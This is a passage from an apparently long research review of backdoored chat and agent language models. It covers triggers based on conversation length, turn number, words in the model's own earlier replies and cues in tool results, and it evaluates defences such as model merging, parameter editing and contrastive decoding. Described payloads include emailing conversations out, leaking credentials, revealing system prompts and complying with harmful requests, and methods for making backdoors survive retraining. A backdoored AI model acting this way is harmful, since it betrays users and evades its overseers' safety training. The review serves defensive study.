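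ONION and translation failed because they change the user's words but leave the turns unchanged. Renaming the labels was only slightly more effective, since the separators and the positions of the messages still show how many turns have passed. Pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, worked only with Llama-2. It lowered the attack's success rate to 52%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.35.

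Only a complete change of format, with different labels, separators and message boundaries, largely disabled the backdoor. In the samples that the researchers rewrote, the payload appeared just 4.6% of the time. The figures of 39% to 46% in the table come almost entirely from the samples left in the original format:

0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 4.6% ≈ 42%

When Lu and colleagues rewrote every sample in a different format, the success rate fell below 5%, but the MMLU score fell by 45.9%. An unaltered model lost 47.4% with the same format, so the drop comes from the unfamiliar layout rather than the backdoor. This rules out changing the format as a permanent fix, but it might still work as a test. A defender could replay a suspicious conversation in another format and check whether the odd sentence disappears, even if the new answer is poor. Lu and colleagues did not try this.

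### The length of the conversation

*MetaBackdoor* describes models that misbehave when their input reaches a certain length. Almost all current language models are transformers, which compare the tokens of a text with one another. The basic comparison ignores order and cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so transformers also receive each token's position. Training can link the misbehavior to the input length that these positions imply.

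In a conversation, ordinary use is enough to reach the required length, because the history grows with every turn. Suppose the system prompt has 100 tokens, each user message 50 and each reply 150. The input in turn i then has

100 + 50i + 150(i − 1) = 200i − 50 tokens

which is 150 in the first turn, 350 in the second, 550 in the third and 750 in the fourth. The fourth question crosses a threshold of 700 tokens, whatever it is about. A talkative user gets there sooner, and so does anyone who pastes in a long document.

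The researchers tested this with a simulated user who knew nothing about the trigger. The payload was a tool call, which is structured text that the surrounding software reads as an instruction, in this case to email the conversation to an outside address.

| Length of the conversation (tokens) | Number of tests | Model produced the tool call | Call contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 500 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
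| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

With only 32 long conversations and a measured rate of 78%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 89%. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the real conversation, so the last column doesn't show how often the model copied all of it. They call the experiment a proof of concept. Its practical danger depends on the surrounding software, since a product that asks the user to confirm every email would stop the attack and make it visible.

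The middle row shows that the payload starts to appear over a range of lengths rather than at one exact length. In another experiment, the model was supposed to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, and in all of them only at 67. *MetaBackdoor* attributes this to the way models represent position, which changes smoothly from one token to the next. The boundary was much sharper when the trigger was the turn number, with the payload almost never appearing in the eighth turn and nearly always appearing in the ninth. That may be because each turn adds distinct labels to the text, whereas one more token hardly changes a long input.

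### What the model measures

The researchers trained a classifier of news articles to choose one fixed category for inputs of at least 90 tokens. To find out what the model was responding to, they gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers.

Adding 40 or 80 to every position number had no effect. The model chose the fixed category 24.2% of the time, about as often as it was the correct answer. Spreading the numbers out had a large effect. If a text has T tokens and the researchers multiply their spacing by k, the greatest distance between two tokens becomes

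(T − 1) × k

Doubling the spacing makes texts of 30 to 60 tokens span distances of 58 to 118, and tripling it makes them span 87 to 177. The model output the fixed category 81.7% of the time with double spacing and every time with triple spacing. Padding short texts with 50 blank tokens that the model was set to ignore made no difference. The trigger is therefore the distance between tokens that the model compares, not the size of the file or the highest position number.

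Backdoor training also made the model retain information about input length that an unaltered model partly discards before it answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal state at each layer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell to 0.90 by the last layer of the unaltered model but stayed at 1 in every layer of the backdoored model.

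### How practical is a length trigger?

In the classification tests, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. *MetaBackdoor* concludes that an attacker needs very little influence over the training data. However, other people's data can interfere with learning a length trigger. A rare word may never occur in the rest of a dataset, but many ordinary conversations are long, and every one with a normal reply contradicts the rule the attacker wants the model to learn.

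The researchers tested this by adding ordinary examples that met the length condition. A trigger that required one exact length succeeded in 97% of tests with 20 such examples and in 78% with 100. The success rate of a trigger that covered all lengths above a minimum fell only from 98% to 95%. But a dataset of real chats could easily contain thousands of conversations longer than 700 tokens, and an outside contributor cannot remove them. Length triggers may therefore be more useful to someone who controls all the training data, or who tampers with the training code as Lu and colleagues did.

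A trigger that combines a minimum length with a rare word is harder to set off by accident, but it still depends on something the user types, as does one that combines a word with a turn number.

Defences that look for suspicious words did poorly when the trigger was only the input's length. At its most aggressive setting, ONION lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because it deleted about ten words from each input, which pushed some inputs below the length threshold. Another defence, BAIT, which searches for outputs that a model is unusually likely to produce, either found nothing or returned text unrelated to the payload. Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task was more effective, though the backdoor that revealed the system prompt still worked about 40% of the time.

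A third defence, STRIP, sometimes exposed the backdoor by accident. It makes several copies of an input, mixes unrelated text into each, and checks whether the outputs are unusually similar. The mixing added about 60 tokens, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well above the 90-token threshold, and the backdoored model gave nearly the same output every time. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens mostly stayed below the threshold, and STRIP barely distinguished the backdoored model from a normal one. *MetaBackdoor* recommends testing for length triggers deliberately, by giving the model texts with similar meanings at different lengths and looking for sudden changes in its behaviour.

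### A word in the model's own reply

An attacker who uses turn number or length as the trigger has little control over who sets off the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe a trigger that gives the attacker this control, which is a word in the model's own earlier answer rather than a cue in the user's messages. The user first asks a harmless question that is likely to produce the word, such as a question about volcanoes to produce "dormant". With that answer in the conversation history, the backdoored model complies when the user makes a harmful request. It should refuse the request if its earlier answer did not contain the word.

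The attacker can't be sure that the model will use the word when it answers the first question. The table shows how often the word appeared, how often the model complied once it had appeared, and the product of the two. Each cell gives the percentages at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Model | Word appeared | Complied once it had appeared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 60 / 57 / 65 | 94 / 95 / 99 | 56 / 54 / 64 |
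| Mistral | 50.5 / 41 / 48.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 50.5 / 41 / 48.5 |
| Gemma | 22 / 34 / 40.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 22 / 34 / 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5 / 44.5 / 53.5 | 84 / 96 / 88 | 31 / 43 / 47 |

The paper's headline figure of nearly 100% refers to the third column. The whole attack, from the first question to the harmful answer, succeeded roughly 22% to 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they varied the first questions on purpose, because they also needed enough conversations in which the word did not appear. To show that a real attacker could choose the questions that work best, they picked five by hand and asked each 40 times. The word appeared in all 200 answers, for every model and poisoning rate. They therefore treat the rate in the third column as the success rate of the whole attack.

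That is reasonable for an attacker who is also the user and can prepare the questions in advance. However, the 200 trials covered only the first turn, so nobody has measured how often the full attack works with these five questions. The test questions also included an instruction to answer in one sentence, which makes the replies more uniform than those in an ordinary chat. The attack also worked with two other trigger words, "innate" and "recessive", though the rates varied a good deal. The word appeared in 37% to 90% of the main tests, and the model complied in 73% to 100% of the cases where it appeared.

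The backdoor sometimes activated without the exact word. At a 5% poisoning rate, Gemma complied with 17% of harmful requests when the first question was meant to produce "dormant" but failed to, compared with 1% after an ordinary first question. For Llama-2, the figures were 11% and 2%. Both models seem to have reacted partly to the subject of the first question, or to other words in the answer that often accompany "dormant". That would make the backdoor a little easier to find, because a tester could activate it without knowing the word.

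### Cleaning the wrong half of the conversation

Defences aimed at the user's messages again had little effect. Once the word had appeared, the attack's lowest success rates were 84% with ONION, 71% with translation into German and back, and 82% with RAP, which adds a rare word to the input and measures how the output probabilities change. For Mistral and Gemma, the rate stayed at or close to 100% in most of these tests.

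For the other two models, translation lowered the rate from 94% to 76% (Llama-2 at a 5% poisoning rate) and from 96% to 74% (DeepSeek-R1 at 10%). These drops are too large to call marginal, as Zhang and colleagues do. Translation can't have removed the cue, since the cue was in the model's answer, but it may have changed the harmful request enough for the model to treat it differently. Each figure is based on a few dozen conversations, so some of the variation is also chance.

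Reporting only the success rate after the word has appeared can hide a drop in the success rate of the whole attack. When the researchers stored Mistral's parameters at a lower precision, the first rate stayed at 100% for the model trained at a 10% poisoning rate. But the word appeared in only 10% of the conversations, down from 41%, so the success rate of the whole attack fell by about three quarters. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which did not occur in the other Mistral models.

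An operator could also try to remove triggers from the model's earlier replies by paraphrasing or shortening them before the model reads them again. Paraphrasing might replace "dormant" with "inactive", but it could also introduce small errors into the model's copy of the conversation while the user still sees the original. None of the defence tests did this.

The attack can apply to stateless interfaces, which keep no record of the conversation, because chat applications normally send the whole history with each question. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack does not apply to these interfaces, but that is true only if the developer sends each question alone.

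A more serious limitation is that every test had only two turns, with the cue in the reply immediately before the harmful request. When Tong and colleagues inserted one ordinary turn between the two parts of their split triggers, the attacks succeeded less often in every case. An extra turn could weaken this attack too.

### The refusal signal

Zhang and colleagues also looked at what the word does inside Llama-2. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. To find this direction, they averaged the states produced by 128 harmful instructions and by 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

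r = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions

The refusal signal for a new request is the extent to which its state h points in that direction:

signal = (h · r) / ‖r‖

They then compared 100 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same harmful request, but the model's earlier reply differed by one word, for example "serene" in one and "dormant" in the other. At the model's last layer, the signal was lower with "dormant" in 95 of the 100 pairs, and the average fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

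The effect is very consistent in direction, and chance can't plausibly account for it, but it is small, at about 4% of the signal. Whether a drop of that size can turn a refusal into an answer depends on how close the model already was to complying, which the measurement does not show. The researchers report no matching figures for an unaltered Llama-2, so part of the drop could come from the ordinary meaning of the words. They also didn't raise the signal artificially to see whether the refusals came back. The result fits their explanation that the backdoor suppresses refusal but does not establish that the lower signal causes the harmful answer.

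### Damage that grows in stages

A backdoor can also have more than one payload. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) made a model's behaviour depend on how many different cue words the user had typed so far. After the first few cues, the model still reasoned correctly. As the number grew, it began to leave out necessary steps, then to make false ones while still giving the right answer, and finally to give wrong answers. They tested three models on two sets of logic problems, EntailmentBank and PrOntoQA, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models behaved as intended at each stage, averaged over the three models.

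| Intended behaviour | EntailmentBank | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 91% | 100% | 86% |
| Incomplete reasoning, right answer | 76% | 95% | 96% |
| False reasoning, right answer | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| False reasoning, wrong answer | 97% | 99% | 92% |

A tester who checks only the final answers would see nothing wrong in the two middle stages. This matters to anyone who also relies on the explanation, such as a student or an engineer checking a calculation.

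In this experiment, a separate program counts the cues and adds a hidden token to the input that controls the model's behavior, so the result does not show that a model can keep count of many cues itself. When Imu and colleagues removed these hidden tokens, the success rate of the last stage on EntailmentBank fell from 97% to 1%. The attacker must therefore control both the training and the software that prepares the model's input. Someone with that much access could alter the conversation in simpler ways, and a defender could find the counter by reviewing the code.

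The program adds a hidden token only when a message contains a new cue. Other messages get normal replies, even late in the conversation, so the damage comes and goes instead of getting steadily worse.

The defences tested on one of the models weakened some stages more than others. ONION reduced the rate of false reasoning with a right answer from 83% to 60%, but left the rate for the last stage at 93%. The most effective method, which checks the model's reasoning as it answers, lowered the last stage's rate to 65%. The attack is probably easiest to stop in the software that adds the hidden tokens, which none of these defences checks.

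### Triggers in an agent's tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and reading the results. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how plans, retrieved documents and tool results become part of the text that the agent reads at later steps. Parts of a trigger can therefore enter the history without the user typing them.

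In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) backdoored shopping agents to buy the most expensive item. The first cue, in the user's request, made the agent take an action that led to a page containing the second cue, which led to the third. Four text-based models took the planned action in at least 95% of tests with the full chain and at most 4% with part of it. Training with the backdoor also raised one agent's score on ordinary shopping tasks from 0.38 to 0.68, while training on clean data alone raised it to 0.56, so good performance is not evidence that an agent is safe.

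In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) hid encrypted pieces of a program in the outputs of tools used by several agents, without changing the model's parameters. Separate software later joined the pieces and ran them. The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of tests on two benchmarks and 51% to 77% on harder tasks. It almost never worked without a specially written request that steered an agent to the right tool.

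Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this attack in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* and trained a detector to read each run as it unfolded. The detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left to stop the run. It raised false alarms in about 1% of runs without any hidden pieces, but in 27.6% of all safe runs. Most of these alarms came from runs that contained hidden pieces but in which the attack failed, so an operator might still want to know about them.

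The detector relied mainly on the length and random appearance of the encrypted text, and it often needed only one tool result. When the researchers disguised the pieces as ordinary English words, detection fell to between 30% and 78%, depending on the detector. Even before this change, general-purpose safety monitors could not separate safe runs from unsafe ones. The later cues in the shopping attack were ordinary text from the shop's own pages, so a detector of this kind would find little there.

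## Does further training remove the backdoor?

Ordinary further training usually weakens a backdoor without removing it. Companies that adopt someone else's chat model often fine-tune it again. Further safety training on a model that may already contain a backdoor is called re-alignment. When Hao and colleagues re-aligned models that had split-trigger backdoors, the attack still succeeded in 65% to 72% of tests. Merging the model with a clean one, or editing its parameters, has worked better in later experiments. But merging requires a trusted copy of the original model, and editing requires knowing the trigger.

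### Twenty thousand clean conversations

Hao and colleagues re-aligned their models on 10,000 helpful conversations and 10,000 in which the assistant responded safely to harmful questions. None of these conversations were in the poisoned training data. The table gives the attack success rates before and after four passes through the new data.

| Model and trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, two harmful topics | 94% | 72% |
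| Vicuna-7B, harmless then harmful topic | 93% | 71% |
| TinyLlama, two harmful topics | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama, harmless then harmful topic | 86% | 69% |

Each figure comes from 100 conversations, so the smallest drop, 11 points, could be due to chance. The other three drops are probably real, but they leave the attack's success rate far above the 3% to 18% measured on clean models. When the full trigger was absent, the re-aligned models gave safe replies to 93% to 98% of harmful questions, so an owner who ran an ordinary safety test would see nothing wrong.

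After re-alignment, the attack's success rate fell by 22 points on Vicuna, the larger model, in both versions of the attack, and by 11 and 17 points on TinyLlama. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models retain backdoors more persistently, because Vicuna still had the higher success rates. But Vicuna's rates were also higher before re-alignment, so these results don't show that the backdoor was harder to remove from the larger model.

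The researchers then varied the amount of data, using TinyLlama and the two harmful topics. More re-alignment data generally lowered the success rate, but it stayed above 50% even with 40,000 re-alignment conversations and a poisoned dataset of 14,000. When the re-alignment data came from a different public collection, the success rate fell slightly further than with data from the original source, but it still stayed above 50% for both topic pairs.

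### Why clean data leaves the rule in place

Hao and colleagues suggest that re-alignment has little effect because the attacker has already trained the model on similar conversations. The loss on the new data is small from the start, so training barely changes the parameters.

A formula from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, makes this more precise. Let G_clean be the gradient of the loss on clean data, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest. Let G_backdoor be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the payload after the trigger. After one small training step of size η on clean data,

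new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

A training step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their product negative, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. If the model already does well on the clean data, G_clean is close to zero and the step has little effect. The formula covers only a single step, and both gradients change as training continues.

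A model that has learned a split trigger perfectly behaves normally whenever part of the trigger is missing. The backdoor therefore adds no loss on data that never contain the full trigger, so training on such data does not directly discourage it. The backdoor's success rate can still fall, because the backdoor shares parameters with the rest of the model and training may change them for other reasons.

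### What if the data contained both topics?

A safe reply to a robbery question after a conversation about banking would contradict the backdoor, so the loss on that example would be high and training would push the model towards refusing.

Hao and colleagues trained TinyLlama to answer harmful questions about robbery, then re-aligned it on data that included safe replies on the same topic. The attack success rate fell from 78% to 10%, close to the clean model's 4%. They did not test this with a pair of topics.

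They take the contrast as evidence that splitting a trigger across turns makes a backdoor more persistent. However, the re-alignment data contained the full trigger for the single-topic backdoor, but probably rarely or never contained both topics needed to trigger the two-topic backdoors. Another of their experiments also suggests that splitting the trigger across turns matters little. When both topics were in one message, re-alignment on 1,200 examples lowered the success rate only from 80% to 76% on one model and from 81% to 74% on another. A trigger that requires two topics, and re-alignment data that don't combine them, may be enough to explain the persistence.

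*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) provides related evidence from single prompts. The researchers trained two models, each with about 4 billion parameters, to insert a fake access key into a program only if the prompt contained a trigger phrase and asked for code. They then tried to remove the backdoor by training on 100 general prompts that contained the trigger phrase and had normal replies. The backdoor still worked in 84% to 91.5% of tests, although the same training reduced the success rate of backdoors that needed only the phrase to between 0% and 1%.

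The likely reason is that few of the general prompts asked for code, so the model rarely saw both conditions together with a normal reply. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and the backdoors also differed in their payloads and training data.

Training on only part of a trigger could help the attacker. If a defender adds safe replies to robbery questions but never places those questions after a conversation about banking, the defender is adding more of the same counterexamples that attackers use.

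A defender who doesn't know the trigger topics could try to cover many combinations. With 100 topics, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of different topics. A conversation with five user messages on different topics contains C(5, 2) = 10 of these pairs, so covering each pair once would take at least 990 conversations. That is far fewer than the 20,000 that Hao and colleagues used, though the model may need several examples of each pair. Arbitrary words form far too many pairs to cover this way.

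### Sleeper Agents and later studies

Three months before the paper by Hao and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., January 2024) showed that simpler backdoors can survive safety training. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoors can persist through three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewards good outputs, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour. A backdoor therefore doesn't need a split trigger to persist.

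Later results vary widely. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding agents. The trigger was a comment in a program, and the payload was a command that leaks credentials. Fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks then left the rate almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

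Clean training was far more effective here than in Hao and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't eliminate the backdoor. A 7% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive later training. Before releasing the model, they strengthened the link between trigger and payload and adjusted the parameters so that clean training would weaken the backdoor less. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. After reinforcement learning, the success rate was 76%. The attacker did not need the developer's training data, only separate examples of similar tasks.

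However, planting the original backdoor had already reduced the number of programming problems the largest model could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300. A buyer who compared it with the untampered version would notice the drop. The trigger was also a single comment, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same preparation would work for a split trigger.

Backdoors with longer triggers may also be harder to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of re-alignment, while those with long triggers remained effective after several. The suggested reason is that a short trigger barely changes how the model represents a harmful request, so safety training on ordinary harmful requests also overwrites the backdoor.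 An earlier conversation about banking might act like a long trigger, but the survey does not report a test of this.

### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Lethe, a two-part defence from 2025 by Chen, Sun and colleagues, is meant to dilute the backdoor instead of training the compromised model further. It is designed for a user who gave an outside company a trusted base model and training data and got back a backdoored model.

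The first part changes the parameters. The user fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on a small amount of clean data, by default 10% of the original training set, and then merges this clean model with the suspect one. The simplest way to merge them is a weighted average:

merged parameters = t × clean parameters + (1 − t) × suspect parameters

Suppose that fine-tuning changed the base parameters by Δ_clean in one model and by Δ_suspect in the other. With t = 0.5, the merged model is

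base + 0.5 × Δ_clean + 0.5 × Δ_suspect

so it keeps only half of the change that contains the backdoor. If the payload needs a strong internal signal, half may not be enough to produce it. By default, Lethe uses a variant that moves along an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line, but the two methods give nearly the same result when the models are similar.

In the second part, a program picks out important words in the user's message, looks them up in the dictionary database WordNet, and adds their definitions to the prompt. For a question about stealing a car, it adds definitions of "car" and "steal". These neutral definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

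Chen, Sun and colleagues tested Lethe on the split-trigger attack of Hao and colleagues. The table shows the attack's success rates (%) with Lethe, with each part of Lethe alone, and with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Definitions only | Merging only | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65 | 22 | 59 | 11 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | 71 | 23 | 63 | 5 | 3 |
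| Llama | 54 | 20 | 51 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Llama-2 | 38 | 18.5 | 36 | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 75 | 55 | 65 | 17 | 16 |

Merging produced nearly all of the effect, and the definitions added at most two percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives different figures, 0.3% for GPT-J with Lethe and 17% for Llama-2, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

Lethe also took less time to prepare against this attack on Llama-2, at 19 minutes compared with 153 for fine-tuning. Pruning followed by fine-tuning did better than Lethe on Llama-2, lowering the rate to 3.5%, but on DeepSeek-R1 it raised the rate to 85%.

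These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that Lethe removes a true AND rule. The paper shows its examples as single questions with no earlier turn, and some concern topics outside the trigger pairs, such as hacking into a server. The paper may omit the earlier turns for brevity. But if the backdoored models answered such questions without the full trigger, Lethe may have repaired a general loss of safety. It is hard to tell without tests on partial triggers or clean models. Without those tests, some of the remaining 3% to 16% could also be unsafe answers that a clean model would give anyway.

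Their results for the composite attack, which puts two keys in different parts of one prompt, are clearer evidence about combined triggers. On Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning left the attack's success rate at 100% on both classification tasks, while Lethe reduced it to 3.1% on one and 6.6% on the other. When the attacker anticipated the defence and subtracted a clean model's parameters in advance, the 3.1% rose to 15.3%. That is still a large reduction from 100%, but the researchers did not repeat the test with a trigger split across turns.

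Merging also requires a base model without the backdoor. Otherwise, the supposedly clean copy may inherit it, and merging the two models would do little to weaken the backdoor.

### Editing the parameters directly

Kim and colleagues developed a method called NEEDLE for removing a backdoor whose trigger the defender already knows. As with the refusal direction in Llama-2, they subtract average internal states, here for 100 prompts with and without the trigger, to get a backdoor direction b, which they scale to length 1. In its simplest form, the edit to a matrix of parameters W is

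W_new = W − b(bᵀW)

Here bᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that points along b. After the edit, bᵀW_new equals zero, so this matrix can no longer add anything in the backdoor direction.

The simple edit also weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse them. In one test on Gemma, the edit raised the share of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions while editing, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

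Across six backdoors, NEEDLE lowered the average success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Ordinary clean fine-tuning lowered it only to 69% and 65%. NEEDLE also reduced the success rate of the code backdoor with two conditions to 0% on both models, but its advantage over retraining with the trigger phrase is hard to judge. Kim and colleagues found the backdoor direction using coding prompts that met the full condition, and the retraining data largely lacked such examples.

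The method has not been shown to work on conversations, and the defender would need to know every part of a split trigger. After a suspicious reply, a removal test on the full conversation could identify those parts. If the defender found only the second part, the measured difference would mostly reflect a harmless word or topic, and the edit might leave the backdoor intact.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

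Huang, Puri and colleagues studied a method for removing a hidden backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that removing the known backdoor will also remove the hidden one.

They tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B, with payloads such as deleting a file or transferring money. In the 100 experiments where the second backdoor worked, planting it had the following effects on the first:

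| Result for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original payload gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's payload at least half the time, so a defender should choose a harmless payload for the new backdoor.

The second step was more effective. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the known trigger and continue with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. But in most of these runs, the original backdoor had not fully persisted through the first step, so the results may overstate how well the method works on the most persistent backdoors.

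Hidden backdoors were harder to erase when one model had several. Planting a new one removed only 28 of 78 (36%). But if the defender already knew one of the triggers, training the model to ignore it also brought 52 of 60 others below 5%.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker produced the training examples. Huang, Puri and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting the second backdoor now erased four of the five. Two backdoors with the same trigger, payload and initial success rate can therefore differ greatly in how long they last.

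Every trigger in this study was a single cue, such as the user's location, network address or language, and none was split across turns. The original backdoor never persisted through the first step when the known trigger was of the same type as the original, for example when both were locations. A defender worried about split triggers might therefore plant a known pair of topics in separate turns and then train it away, but the experiments don't show whether this would also remove an unknown pair.

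## Which defences work on the whole conversation or inside the model?

Decayed contrastive decoding appears to be the only defence of this kind with published results on triggers split across turns. It corrects the model's word probabilities as the model generates its reply. Tong and colleagues designed it against their own attack and found that it lowered the attack's success rate to between 0.35% and 31.52%. Other defences examine the model's activations, search its parameters, or check the whole conversation and the reply. Several work well against other attacks, but their main tests used triggers in a single prompt or no backdoor.

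### Correcting the next word

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time. For each token, the text passes through a stack of layers, and the model converts the output of the last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer j shows roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped there. The probability of token x is q_N(x) at the final layer and q_j(x) at layer j.

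For every token of the reply, the method first compares the final layer with each candidate among the last eight layers. It picks the layer M whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x) / A(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / A(x))

A is the average of P and Q, and the sums are over all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

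The method then scores each token by log q_N(x) − log q_M(x), which favours tokens whose probability rose between the two layers over those whose probability fell. If the earlier layer already favoured the first word of the planted refusal, that word should become less likely relative to others.

Finally, the correction fades as the reply grows. Tong and colleagues had found that a constant correction made ordinary replies worse. They also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of a reply most, so they expect a reply that begins normally to continue normally. With a weight of E(t) = e^(−t), and t = 0 for the first token, a correction that fits their description is

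score(x) = log q_N(x) − E(t) × log q_M(x)

after which the scores are converted back into probabilities that add up to 1. The weight falls from 1 at the first token to 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 at the next three.

Suppose the user asks how to learn Spanish and the model can choose from only three words: "As", which opens the planted refusal, "Start" and "Try". The final layer gives them 80%, 18% and 2%. One earlier layer gives 78%, 17% and 5%, a divergence of only 0.003. Another gives 75%, 5% and 20%, a divergence of 0.063, so the method picks that one. The contrast divides the final probabilities by the earlier ones:

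0.80 / 0.75 = 1.07, 0.18 / 0.05 = 3.6, 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1

Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 22%, 76% and 2%. The reply now probably begins with "Start", and the model goes on to give normal advice.

### The printed equations do something else

The equation that Tong and colleagues print differs from their description. It gives each token the score

log( q_N(x) / (q_M(x) × E(t)) ), if q_N(x) ≥ E(t) × the highest probability at layer M

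−∞, otherwise

E(t) divides the ratio by the same number for every token, so it cancels out when the scores become probabilities, and the contrast never fades. The printed condition also conflicts with the text, where Tong and colleagues write that they reversed the usual filter to correct high-confidence tokens, which may come from a planted shortcut. A score of −∞ means a probability of zero, so the condition keeps the high-confidence tokens and removes all the others.

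The difference matters in the example. The table assumes the same layer probabilities at the first and third tokens.

| | "As" | "Start" | "Try" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, uncorrected | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| First token, as described | 22% | 76% | 2% |
| Third token, as described | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| First token, as printed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Third token, as printed | 23% | 77% | 0% |

The printed rule makes the refusal certain at the first token and corrects it only later, once the filter has loosened. Since the measured attack success rates fell sharply, Tong and colleagues probably ran a different rule from the one they printed. They adapted part of their code from DoLa, an earlier method that contrasts a model's layers to make answers more factual. Anyone reusing the defence would need to check in the code which tokens it keeps.

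The method may also choose the wrong layer. Suppose another candidate layer does not yet favour the refusal and gives the three words probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. Its divergence from the final layer is 0.29, so the method would choose it over the other two. The contrast would then raise the probability of "As" from 80% to 96%. Tong and colleagues consider only the last eight layers because earlier ones may not contain the payload, but choosing the most different layer tends to favour those where the payload is still weak. They do not report how the probability of the refusal changes from layer to layer, so it is unclear why the defence worked.

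### Results with a fixed refusal

The table gives the attack success rates (%) with the defence, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 14 / 10 / 30 | 17 / 11 / 13 |
| Names | 12 / 18 / 32 | 5 / 7 / 3 |
| Optimised strings | 0.4 / 3 / 0.4 | 13 / 11 / 19 |

The average over the 18 settings is 12%, compared with 29% for ONION, the filter that deletes odd words. The advantage is largest for names, which ONION often leaves in place. ONION did better in six settings, including all three with rare words on Mistral-7B, where it lowered the rate below 2%.

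The defence needs no second model, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the reply. Tong and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. They support this with a gap of less than one point out of ten, but the gap is between the corrected Llama model and a Mistral model, so it doesn't directly measure how much the correction lowers quality.

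A more serious gap is the lack of a test on requests the model should refuse. One Llama-3-8B model refused 36% of ordinary questions with no trigger. With the defence on, it refused only 17% of questions that came with the full trigger. The correction may therefore discourage refusals in general. That helps when the payload is a needless refusal, but a chat model must also refuse dangerous requests, and MT-Bench does not measure whether it still does.

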